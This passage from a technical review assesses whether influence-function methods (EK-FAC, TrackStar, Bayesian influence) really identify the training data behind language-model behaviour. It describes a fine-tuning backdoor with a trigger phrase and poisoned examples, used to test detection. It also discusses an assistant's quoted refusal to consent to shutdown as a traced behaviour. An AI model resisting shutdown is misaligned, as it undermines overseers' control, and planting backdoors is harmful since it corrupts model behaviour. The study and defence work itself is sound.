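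Bae and colleagues object to retraining as the standard of comparison. Earlier analyses used strong regularization or trained to convergence to make retraining comparable with the estimates, and people don't usually train neural networks that way. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between depth and the components of the mismatch, and the linearization error fell as networks became wider, so larger networks don't necessarily have worse scores. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use for validation.

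Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence methods did poorly on most of their tasks, and that simply comparing a language model's internal representations of two texts did better.

One is approximation error. If the curvature matrix $H$ has a much lower rank than the number of parameters, they argue, damping takes over and

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

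The score is then roughly the dot product of the document's gradient and the query's gradient. It measures whether the two push the parameters in similar directions, but no longer corrects for the rest of the training data.

However, low rank alone doesn't guarantee this. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h + \lambda)$, which is close to $1/\lambda$ only when $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. The 2023 study set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the mean curvature. A direction with ten times the mean curvature then has $h = 100\lambda$, and one with a tenth of the mean has $h = \lambda$. The inverse is about 50 times smaller in the first direction, so curvature can still affect the ranking. The argument is stronger for methods with heavier damping.

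Li and colleagues also argue that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and that gradients become unstable near the end of training. A score may therefore depend on when training stopped. The PBRF answers part of this objection because it doesn't require convergence, but it still describes the model at the point where training stopped, and a slightly earlier or later model could give a different list.

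Their most basic objection is that influence functions are defined by a change in parameters, whereas researchers want to know about a change in behaviour. Li and colleagues found that harmful and harmless fine-tuning data moved a model's parameters about equally far, although only the harmful data undid its safety training. This shows that the distance moved is a bad measure of behaviour. But an influence score on a query multiplies the shift in parameters by the query's gradient, so two shifts of the same length can have very different scores. The score still doesn't fully capture behaviour, because it concerns the probability of one fixed completion, and the model may express the same attitude or method in many other words.

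Li and colleagues think that earlier successes with language models probably depended on the choice of case studies. That suspicion is hard to dismiss for the finding about abstraction, which rests partly on a few displayed documents that a reader can connect to the query in hindsight. The experiments by Li and colleagues give reason to doubt rankings of pretraining documents, but they didn't test any such rankings. They used fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and they didn't test EK-FAC. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a limited range of models and tasks.

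### Where the readings part

**Do the scores predict retraining?** Accurate predictions would favour the generalization reading, since the difference between a local response and a document's role in training would then matter less in practice. Failed predictions would count against that reading but wouldn't decide between the other two, because failures are already expected under the update reading. Deciding between those two would require comparing the scores with the PBRF or with further training. Retraining with one document removed at a time is also a questionable standard, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, because the result varies with the randomness of training and can miss effects that documents have as a group.

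**Do the top documents have the relevant property?** Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier studies of pretraining data didn't explicitly verify this. A document may score highly because of another feature that tends to occur alongside the property. In the Hal scene, the computer says "I enjoy working with human beings", and in the answer to the shutdown query, the assistant says "I enjoy living and learning". The two texts share both a theme and a way of starting a sentence, and the document's rank alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

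**Does the trend with size hold under other methods?** If larger models draw on more abstract documents, the trend should also appear with different damping, layers and curvature approximations. If it appears only with one set of choices, the method may be creating it. Papers also disagree about what the original study found. Sindlinger and colleagues summarize the 2023 study as finding that surface features drive the scores rather than meaning, which is close to the opposite of what Grosse and colleagues concluded about their largest model.

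**Does changing the named kinds of text change behaviour?** A counterfactual test changes the training data, trains a model and measures its behaviour. Researchers can test where the objection to shutdown came from by leaving out stories about machines that want to survive from the start of training. Training a finished model further on such stories tests something closer to the update reading, and the model could respond strongly even if it first learned to object from other texts. Neither result would validate the influence scores unless they also picked out effective documents better than a simple topic search, because anyone could guess that stories about AI affect what a model says about itself.

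## Do the scores predict what retraining does?

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF, partly because retraining without single documents would have taken too much compute. This check can show whether EK-FAC computes the PBRF accurately, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict what happens when someone changes the data and retrains the model. Researchers have mostly tested such predictions on much smaller models or on fine-tuning.

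### The check against the PBRF

The PBRF is hard to compute because it is the solution to an optimization problem that involves a lot of randomness. Grosse and colleagues were not confident they could solve it accurately for a large model, so they began with small ones, where they could run the optimizer until it converged. They trained networks with two hidden layers on standard regression data and on images of digits and clothing, and a 20-layer network on small photographs. For a given test example, they took 500 random training examples and computed how each one changed the test loss under the PBRF. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these changes and the influence estimates, and averaged it over ten runs with different test examples.

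They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with the gradient dot product, which leaves out curvature. On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the dot product did. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on the 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries: shutdown, inflation, the bullet without gravity, the plan for making paperclips and the false answer about Canada's prime minister. Here they could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimization steps. The result was the same, and they describe the EK-FAC estimates as closely aligned with the PBRF. The top documents under EK-FAC also looked more sensible and clearly shared words with the query, while those under the gradient dot product had no noticeable relationship to it.

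This is good evidence that the curvature correction is useful, at least in models of up to 810 million parameters. But at that size the highest-scoring documents mostly show surface overlap, and the check did not include the larger models that the claim about abstraction is based on.

If the 500 documents for the language model were chosen at random, as in the small experiments, the chance that any of them would be in the top 100 of a scan of 10 million is about 0.5%. The published lists come from the very top of such scans, and a correlation over ordinary documents is weak evidence that the order there is right. Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so the scores could all be ten times too large and still correlate perfectly. The check therefore doesn't support reading a score of 0.1 as a change of 0.1 in log-probability.

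### How closely EK-FAC solves its own equations

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower test, comparing EK-FAC with conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that needs no Kronecker factors. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. For each of ten test passages, they used each method to rank 500 candidate training passages.

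EK-FAC's rankings had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.61 with those from conjugate gradient, compared with 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.22 for the gradient dot product. Computing EK-FAC through the MLP weights only, as Grosse and colleagues did, lowered its correlation to 0.52, which Bao and colleagues don't consider a substantial loss. Conjugate gradient took about 15 minutes per test passage. EK-FAC took 70 minutes to set up and then under four seconds per passage, so it takes less total time for five or more passages.

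A correlation of 0.61 isn't high for a model this small. However, a rank correlation weights all 500 candidates equally. If most of them have scores close to zero, two methods can order those differently and still agree on the top ten. Bao and colleagues chose conjugate gradient as the reference to avoid the computation needed for the PBRF or retraining, and its own estimates depend on how long it runs.

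Bao and colleagues also give some evidence on damping, from a test in which they used each method to find the sentences that state a given fact. With a model of 560 million parameters, the gap between influence functions and the gradient dot product was relatively small at the heaviest damping they tried. They conclude that influence scores degenerate into gradient dot products when damping is large, which supports the theoretical argument in the 2024 study by Li and colleagues. The test doesn't show that Grosse and colleagues used too much damping in their 2023 study, because they set it relative to each layer's mean curvature, while Bao and colleagues used fixed values.

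Zhu and Cangelosi argue from a derivation that EK-FAC's error should be much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. The derivation assumes that EK-FAC finds the right directions in parameter space and gets only the amount of curvature along them wrong. That is a large assumption, because the directions come from the Kronecker factors, which rest on a crude independence assumption. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the error from the Kronecker structure would remain even with unlimited data for fitting.

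### Why the tests retrain on half the data

Leave-one-out retraining is a poor test for language models partly because removing one document changes the model so little. Even on identical data, two training runs usually produce different parameters, and therefore different probabilities for a given answer, because the random starting parameters or the order of the documents differs. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining a training example's influence as an average over that randomness.

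Measuring the average effect of removing one document may take many runs. Suppose that a query's log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that removing the document lowers it by 0.1 on average, which would be a high score for the 52-billion-parameter model. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 200 runs with the document and 200 without it. If removing a group of documents has a joint effect of 2, one run with the group and one without will nearly always show the right direction.

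The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses large groups for this reason. Researchers draw $R$ random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time. They train a model on every subset $S_r$ and record the query's log-probability $f_q(\theta_{S_r})$. They also predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores $s_q(i)$ of the documents in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the results:

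$$\text{LDS}_q = \rho_S\left(\Big(\sum_{i \in S_r} s_q(i)\Big)_{r=1}^{R},\; \big(f_q(\theta_{S_r})\big)_{r=1}^{R}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the scores rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and a value near 0 means they don't help predict the order. Researchers usually report the mean over many queries.

The model with one parameter and the training numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 can serve as an example again. Let the query be the number 4, with log-probability $-\tfrac12(4-\theta)^2$ up to a constant. At $\theta = 3$, the influence scores of the four numbers are $-0.5$, $-0.25$, $0$ and $0.75$. Training on a subset moves the parameter to the subset's mean. For five of the possible subsets of two numbers, this gives:

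| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after training | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.125 | 2 |
| 2, 6 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | −0.25 | 3 | −1.125 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | −0.50 | 4 | −2.000 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | −0.75 | 5 | −3.125 | 5 |

Two subsets are each off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2. The LDS is $1 - 6 \times 2 / (5 \times 24) = 0.9$. The ranks differ because training on 3 and 6 moves the parameter to 4.5, past the query, while the influence scores are calculated as if moving further in a good direction always helps.

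Training this small model involves no randomness. If noise had swapped the results for the third and fourth subsets, the LDS would have dropped to 0.8, even though the scores were just as good. Even perfect scores can therefore get an LDS below 1, so an LDS is hard to judge on its own. It is most useful for comparing methods on the same training runs.

Removing a group as large as half the data is a far bigger change than the small reweighting the formula is derived for, and Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation got much worse as they removed larger shares. An experimenter therefore has to choose between removing so little data that noise hides the effect and removing so much that the scores may fail for a reason that has little to do with single documents.

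### EK-FAC on GPT-2

The usual benchmark for language models pairs GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with training text from WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, used it to evaluate methods for compressing gradients. They divided the text into passages of 512 tokens, the same length as the documents in the 2023 study, and used that study's rule for damping the curvature. Unlike that study, they computed influence through the attention layers as well as the MLP layers.

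They computed the LDS using results from 100 training runs, each on half of the passages. The developers of Kronfluence, an influence-function package, had made these results public. The queries were passages that the models had not trained on. Of the methods that can scale to models with billions of parameters, EK-FAC did best in their evaluation against retraining, ahead of alternatives including K-FAC, which lacks the eigenvalue correction, and a plain gradient dot product. They note that an earlier comparison had reached the same conclusion.

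Heo and colleagues also ran a removal test, which is closer to how people use ranked lists. They added up each training passage's scores over 50 validation passages and removed the 50 to 300 passages with the highest totals. They then retrained GPT-2 on the rest, with five random seeds, and measured how much worse it predicted the validation passages. Predictions worsened more when they removed passages selected by their own compressed version of EK-FAC than when they removed passages selected by rival compression methods.

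Their method compresses each passage's gradient from 162 megabytes to 384 kilobytes by keeping little more than the signs of a limited number of coordinates, and its LDS was still close to that of uncompressed K-FAC. Heavy compression can therefore preserve whatever part of the scores predicts retraining. This makes it less likely that compression seriously distorted the scores in the 2023 study, although Grosse and colleagues compressed the queries' gradients and used a different technique.

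These tests are easier than the case that matters for the abstraction claim, which involves an assistant's answers with origins spread across a web-scale corpus. In the removal test, each query was a whole Wikipedia passage from the same source as the training text. Every run started from the same published GPT-2 weights and went through the WikiText passages three times, so the runs shared everything GPT-2 had learned in pretraining. The model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, roughly one four-hundredth as many as the largest model in the 2023 study.

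Heo and colleagues judged that retraining larger models would take too much compute. For these, they used instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured only how well each compressed method reproduced the ranking from uncompressed EK-FAC. To justify this, they compared 28 configurations on GPT-2 and found that the ones that agreed more with EK-FAC's top 20 also had a higher LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

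Measuring agreement with EK-FAC is a reasonable way to compare compression methods, but it can't validate EK-FAC itself. If EK-FAC's rankings were wrong for a 32-billion-parameter model, a method that copied them would still get a perfect score, and a method that predicted retraining better would score lower for disagreeing with them.

### The negative results on fine-tuned models

Basu and colleagues found influence estimates unreliable in deep image classifiers, and the 2024 study by Li and colleagues reported poor results for fine-tuned language models. That study gave three explanations, and the 2026 paper on counterfactual specifications, by three of the same researchers, adds a fourth. Influence methods need a number to represent the behaviour, usually the loss on the whole response. If only a few words of the response carry the behaviour, that loss may mostly measure something else.

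To test this, Li and colleagues took school science questions with answers and explanations, and gave some examples a wrong answer and others an explanation that didn't match the question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on this data, then used several gradient-based methods to look for each kind of error. They scored the methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

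The methods found wrong answers with areas of 0.64 to 0.94 when they tracked the model's score for the answer token, but 0.11 to 0.13 when they tracked the loss on the explanation. The pattern reversed for mismatched explanations, where a plain gradient comparison scored 0.60 when it tracked the explanation and 0.24 when it tracked the answer's lead over the other choices. So even with the same model and training data, a ranking could be nearly useless for one question about the model and good for another.

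In a second experiment, they planted a backdoor with training examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain kind of context. The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer in 80.9 per cent of such cases. The methods were then tested on finding the poisoned examples, where a random ranking scored 0.11. Gradient similarity compares the gradients of the query and the training example in the finished model, while TracIn adds up such comparisons over versions of the model saved during training. TRAK and LESS first compress the gradients by projection.

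| Method | Tracking the whole response | Tracking the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Comparing internal representations, which involves no gradients, scored 0.49. This simple method beats or matches everything else in the first column, much as in the 2024 study, and only TracIn with the answer token clearly does better. The researchers then removed the tenth of the training data that TracIn with the answer token ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again. Afterwards the backdoor worked about 5 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The overall pattern also held for two other models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

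This proper counterfactual test on a fairly large model shows that a gradient-based ranking can identify the examples responsible for a behaviour. It doesn't validate the 2023 study's method, because the language-model experiments didn't include EK-FAC. The examples behind a planted backdoor are also easy to find because they share a trigger and a purpose, whereas the influences that Grosse and colleagues describe are spread thinly over many documents with little in common on the surface.

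For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of the assistant's full reply, including its polite phrasing and sentence structure as well as its refusal. If the refusal tokens are a small part of the total, the top documents may reflect the style of the reply more than the wish to keep running. Scoring only the words "I do not consent" would be one way to find out.

The backdoor experiment also suggests how much the scores can vary between training runs. Li and colleagues kept the data fixed and used three random seeds. With the whole response as target, TracIn's score of 0.48 had a standard deviation of 0.22 across the seeds, and the standard deviation for the comparison of representations was 0.28. A researcher with only one of those models could have concluded that either of these methods worked well or that it hardly worked. The combination that did best was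 much more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

### Removing a document and giving it less weight

The straight-line approximation ranked the four numbers correctly, but it can get the order wrong even in a model that is almost as simple.

Fitting the line $y = \theta x$ by least squares to the points (1, 0), (1, 1.2), (1, 1.2) and (3, 3.2) gives a slope of 1. Removing the first point raises the slope by 0.091, and removing the last lowers it by 0.2. The influence-function formula predicts a rise of 0.083 and a fall of 0.05, so it wrongly ranks the first point as more influential. The last point lies far from the others and largely determines the slope, so the fitted line passes close to it. This makes its gradient small, and the formula therefore understates its effect by a factor of four.

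The model here is convex, training is exact and there is no damping, so the two rankings differ because slightly changing an example's weight is a different intervention from removing the example completely. Something similar could happen with a document that a language model has memorized. The document's gradient is small because the model predicts it well, yet removing the document might change a related answer considerably. How common this is in pretraining data would have to be tested.

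Li and colleagues show the same effect on a real dataset. They define a training example's influence as the average difference in a measured behaviour between the original model and one trained after an intervention on that example. This influence depends on the choice of behaviour, intervention and training process.

Researchers used a logistic regression model that classifies images of clothing. The model has a single best solution, so they could compute the quantities being compared accurately and change one choice at a time. Removing an example produced different rankings from giving it extra weight, and the rankings diverged further as the change in weight varied. Tracking the score for the correct class instead of the loss also changed the order significantly.

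The training process affected the rankings most. Rankings based on five steps of further training stayed close to those based on one step. But the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which assumes that the model fully converges to its new optimum, was almost uncorrelated with the one-step ranking. This complicates the proposal to use further training as the standard of comparison, because the answer may depend on how long that training lasts.

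They also held the three choices fixed and compared the exact results with their straight-line approximations. The two agreed well for small changes in weight and less well as the changes grew. They found the same pattern in a small neural network for photographs. So disagreement with retraining doesn't by itself show that influence scores are inaccurate. Showing that requires comparing the scores with a reference that uses the same three choices, such as the PBRF.

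### Methods that follow the training path

An influence score is computed only from the finished model. In the backdoor experiment, comparing gradients in the finished model scored 0.22 with the answer token, while TracIn, which repeats the comparison at several points in training, scored 0.87. This is possibly because a fine-tuned model already fits the poisoned examples well by the end of training, so their gradients have become small or unstable, while the versions saved earlier still show what the model was learning from those examples.

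A more exact approach is to differentiate the training process itself, which researchers call unrolling. Suppose each step of training moves the parameters against the gradient with step size $\eta$. Let $u_t$ be the sensitivity of the parameters after $t$ steps to a document's extra weight $\epsilon$, and $H_t$ the curvature of the training loss at that point. Then

$$u_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,u_t \;-\; \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta_t)$$

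The first term carries forward the document's effects on the parameters from earlier steps, which fade fastest in directions of high curvature. The second term is the document's effect at the current step. Unlike the PBRF, this calculation can capture the influence of a document that mattered early in training but whose gradient has since vanished.

In the four-number example, unrolling and the influence formula give different results when training stops early. Starting from $\theta = 0$, one step with $\eta = 0.5$ moves the parameter to 1.5. If the 6 had zero weight, the step would move it to 0.75, so removing the 6 changes the result by $-0.75$. Unrolling gives exactly this change. The influence formula at 1.5 gives $-1.125$, because it describes where the parameter would settle if training continued to the end.

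Exact unrolling needs the parameters and the curvature at every step, which is demanding for a long training run. SOURCE, a method that Bae and colleagues published in 2024, reduces the work by combining unrolling with a formula like the one influence functions use. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, it is more accurate when training has many possible end points, when the optimizer favours some of them, or when training has several stages. Bao and colleagues report that SOURCE outperformed influence functions on GPT-2 and on BERT, an older language model of similar size, but they had no implementation to include in their own comparison.

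Methods that use more of the training history do better in these comparisons, but the comparisons again use GPT-2. Applying such a method to a finished model also requires versions saved during its training, which developers have not released for many models.

Kreer and colleagues take another route, which still needs only the finished model. Their Bayesian influence function avoids inverting a curvature matrix. It draws many random variations of the trained parameters, favouring those that keep the training loss low and stay close to the original, and records two numbers for each: the loss $\ell_i$ on document $i$ and the measured quantity $f$ for the query. The score is the negative covariance between them:

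$$\text{BIF}(z_i, f) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

If the query's log-probability tends to be high in the variations where the document's loss is low, the document supports the query. In the four-number example, if we leave out the pull towards the original parameters, $\theta$ varies around 3 with a variance of 1/4. For the query 5, the method predicts that removing the 6 changes the log-probability by $-1.53$, compared with $-1.5$ from the ordinary formula and a true change of $-2.5$. The method is slightly closer because the covariance includes the effect of curvature in the loss and the log-probability, which the ordinary formula approximates with straight lines.

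Kreer and colleagues report that their scores predict the results of retraining as well as the best influence-function approximations do, and often better than other strong ones. EK-FAC needs an initial fit that takes a lot of compute, growing with the cube of the layer width, but each query afterwards takes fairly little. Their Bayesian method needs no such fit, but it runs the model on every document and every query for each random variation, so they recommend it for small numbers of queries or for tracing influence between single tokens. When they applied it to an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked words to their translations, such as "She" to "elle". The method's sampling can go wrong, and they acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how to set its main parameters.

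For an image classifier, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC picked similar and sometimes identical training images as the most influential. The two methods make different approximations, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two EK-FAC rankings. However, both scores are calculated around the final parameters, and to first order the Bayesian score equals a damped influence function. The methods could give similar estimates of how the finished model would respond to a document and both be wrong about what it learned from that document during training.

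## Do top-ranked documents contain what the model learned from?

An LDS uses all the scores, but the findings about abstraction and procedures come from reading the few documents at the top of each list. A method could predict the results of retraining fairly well and still rank the wrong texts at the top. To check the top of a list, researchers need queries whose answers the model is already known to have learned from specific training texts.

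### Removing the text that teaches a rule

Sindlinger and colleagues created such queries by controlling the training data of small GPT-2-style models. They chose a property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun, and collected all the sentences they could find with that property. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. If only the model trained on the full corpus handles a query correctly, it presumably learned to do so from the removed sentences. They then ranked training sentences by their influence on these queries and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

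They tested four grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For reflexives, a pair might be "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For quantifiers after *there*, it might be "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Negative polarity items are words such as *anymore*, which can follow "I'm not playing" but not "I'm playing". Wh-island effects concern word order in questions, such as "Which girls ran?" versus "Which ran girls?".

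The researchers trained models on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The model trained on the most data had 356 million parameters, and the others had about 125 million.

They also tested facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The model had to pick the right answer from a list of candidates under three wordings. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common. Common Corpus contained few of these facts, so they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

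The table shows how removing the text affected the models with the most data. The last two columns give the number of queries that only one of the two models got right.

| Property | Accuracy with the text (%) | Accuracy without it (%) | Right only with it | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after *there* | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 |
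| Wh-island effects | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 158 |

For the first two properties, almost every changed answer got worse, so the removed text was very probably responsible. For the other properties, many answers improved. The researchers trained each model only once and shuffled the data differently for each, so some answers would probably have changed anyway. If chance improves answers as often as it makes them worse, it could account for about a quarter of the wh-island queries in the fourth column and more than half of the facts. Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of the improved facts by competition between answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model may be more likely to choose Prague as the Czech capital.

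### How often the scores found the removed text

The researchers compared K-FAC with two other scoring methods, GradSim and TrackStar. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients of both the training text and the queries, which reduces the weight of features that all the queries share. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024).

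For each query, they ranked about 5 million sentences by the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct version $s^+$ and on the incorrect version $s^-$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

A training sentence about boys getting hurt should influence both versions of the reflexive example about equally, so its difference is small. A sentence that uses *himself* correctly should have a larger difference.

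As a baseline, they used BM25, a standard search method that matches words and doesn't look at the model at all. In a common form, its score for a query $q$ and a document $d$ is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{n_t}{n_t + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{d}\,)}$$

Here $n_t$ is how often the word $t$ occurs in the document, $\text{IDF}(t)$ is higher for rarer words, $|d|$ is the document's length and $\bar{d}$ is the average length. The constant $k$ controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the score is reduced for long documents. An influence method that can't beat BM25 is no better than a word search at finding the text in question, though it may still describe the model accurately.

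For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, these percentages of the top ten sentences came from the removed set:

| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after *there* | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-island effects | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, the best result was 35 per cent on Common Corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. These results are far above chance, because ten random sentences would almost never include one about a given fact. The sentences behind all the tested facts together made up about 1 per cent of either corpus.

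BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly and did about as well as K-FAC on wh-island effects, but it did worse on the other properties. Reflexives were an easy case for BM25 because the researchers had selected the removed sentences by their reflexive pronouns, and the two versions of a query differ only in the pronoun, so BM25 was searching for almost the same thing as the filter. BM25 did poorly on facts partly because contrasting the two versions of a query leaves only the names of the two answers to match. It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

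The labels are also imperfect. In a hand check of 100 candidate sentences, only 62 per cent of those the wh-island filter selected had the property, and the filter found only 62 per cent of the sentences that had it. The true recovery rate for this phenomenon could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the table.

If the scores reflect what a model learned from, they should also find the removed text more often for queries the model learned to answer from that text than for other queries. They usually did, but the difference was rather small for reflexives and wh-island effects. For these two, the scores seem mostly to find sentences with similar grammar, whether or not those sentences taught the model to answer the query.

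The contrast between correct and incorrect sentences also mattered, since ranking by the correct sentence alone found much less of the removed text for reflexives and negative polarity items. Grosse and colleagues ranked documents by their influence on the completion alone. For the shutdown query, subtracting each document's influence on an equally polite reply that agrees to be shut down would remove some of the matches to the original reply's style.

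### What the other top sentences had in common with the query

Most of the grammatical sentences outside the removed set still had a relevant feature. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help with "The boy hurt himself" because it also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity items, some sentences contained a negation but no polarity item.

These were not enough on their own to teach the rule, because they stayed in the second model's training data and that model got the queries wrong. They may still have helped in combination with the removed sentences.

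Sindlinger and colleagues also checked whether the recovered sentences with the target property used the same word as the query. With the largest model and K-FAC, 96 per cent of those for reflexives contained the same pronoun as the query. For negative polarity items, 79 per cent contained the same item and 17 per cent a different one, such as *ever* where the query had *anymore*. The sentences recovered with the right grammar were therefore mainly ones that repeated the relevant word.

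For facts, the top ten sentences were further from what a reader would expect. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent mentioned both names, and 66 per cent mentioned just one. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments also contained one of the names. The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. Other sentences expressed the same relation with a different answer, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" with neither name.

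A model might learn from such sentences which names are common answers, but not which city belongs to which country. The removal test for facts was also the least clean, so it is hard to tell how many of these sentences are errors and how many affected the answer.

### Stating a fact and raising its probability

A document states a fact if a reader could infer the fact from it, and it raises the fact's probability if training on it makes the model more likely to give that answer. A document can do one without the other. A clear statement of something the model already knows may change the model very little, while a text that merely repeats a name could make that name a more likely answer.

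Chang and colleagues measured both for a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on English C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They scored the whole corpus, which the 2023 study did not do. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored it, which took 87 terabytes but let them reuse the gradients for every query. The queries were 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in.

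A separate language model judged whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. People who checked a sample of its judgements disagreed with about one in eight. To measure the effect on the answer, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They did this for each of the top ten passages and averaged the results.

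| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its curvature correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| The same, also without scaling gradients to equal length | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

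The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a passage stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Text embeddings, which compare passages by meaning, were better than TrackStar at finding such passages, but the passages they retrieved affected the model less than those from any other method except unscaled gradients. TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much as BM25's.

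The researchers ran the same comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with labels showing which sentences state which fact. Training on the labelled sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent on average, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar selected. Even a perfect search for sentences that state the fact would therefore have found training data with less effect on this model than the data selected by influence scores.

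This is good evidence for the update reading, because the scores identified text that changed the finished model. It is weaker evidence about where the model originally learned the facts. BM25's passages may have had only a small effect on the finished model because it had already learned the facts from passages like them. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the most common facts in the corpus, for which TrackStar found fewer passages that state them. They used a single extra step because retraining a model of this size without chosen passages would have taken too much compute.

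Many of the high-ranking passages that don't state the fact are still related to it. For the question of whom Disneyland is named after, TrackStar's top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which matches the relation in the question but doesn't give the answer. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage is a biography that mentions his birth in Amsterdam, from which one could guess Dutch. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage is about another Alemayehu, who writes about Ethiopia. The first name may have led the model to predict Addis Ababa.

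Other passages look like errors. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top result advertises a podcast about comics and nineties nostalgia. One passage that ranked highly for the answer "English" is mostly repeated notices that an entry is available only in certain languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that small similarities add up when a passage repeats the same text.

A test with few candidates can miss such errors. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when picking out the right sentences from about 300 alternatives per fact. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, its score fell to 0.001. The researchers traced this mostly to TRAK's choice of gradient and its lack of scaling, so EK-FAC would not necessarily fail in the same way. Grosse and colleagues also gave all their documents the same length, which should reduce the problem of long passages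 with large gradients. But good results on hundreds of candidates are weak evidence that a method will rank the right documents at the top when it searches millions.

TrackStar found more passages that state the fact in question as models grew from 154 million to 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and as each model saw more training text. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. Compression is unlikely to explain the trend. By that point, storing more numbers per passage improved results little for the smaller models but was still helping for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the largest model's result is probably an underestimate. The trend concerns simple facts, where a useful document is one that contains the answer, so it doesn't show that larger models draw on text with an abstract relation to the query.

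### Generic topics in place of the target trait

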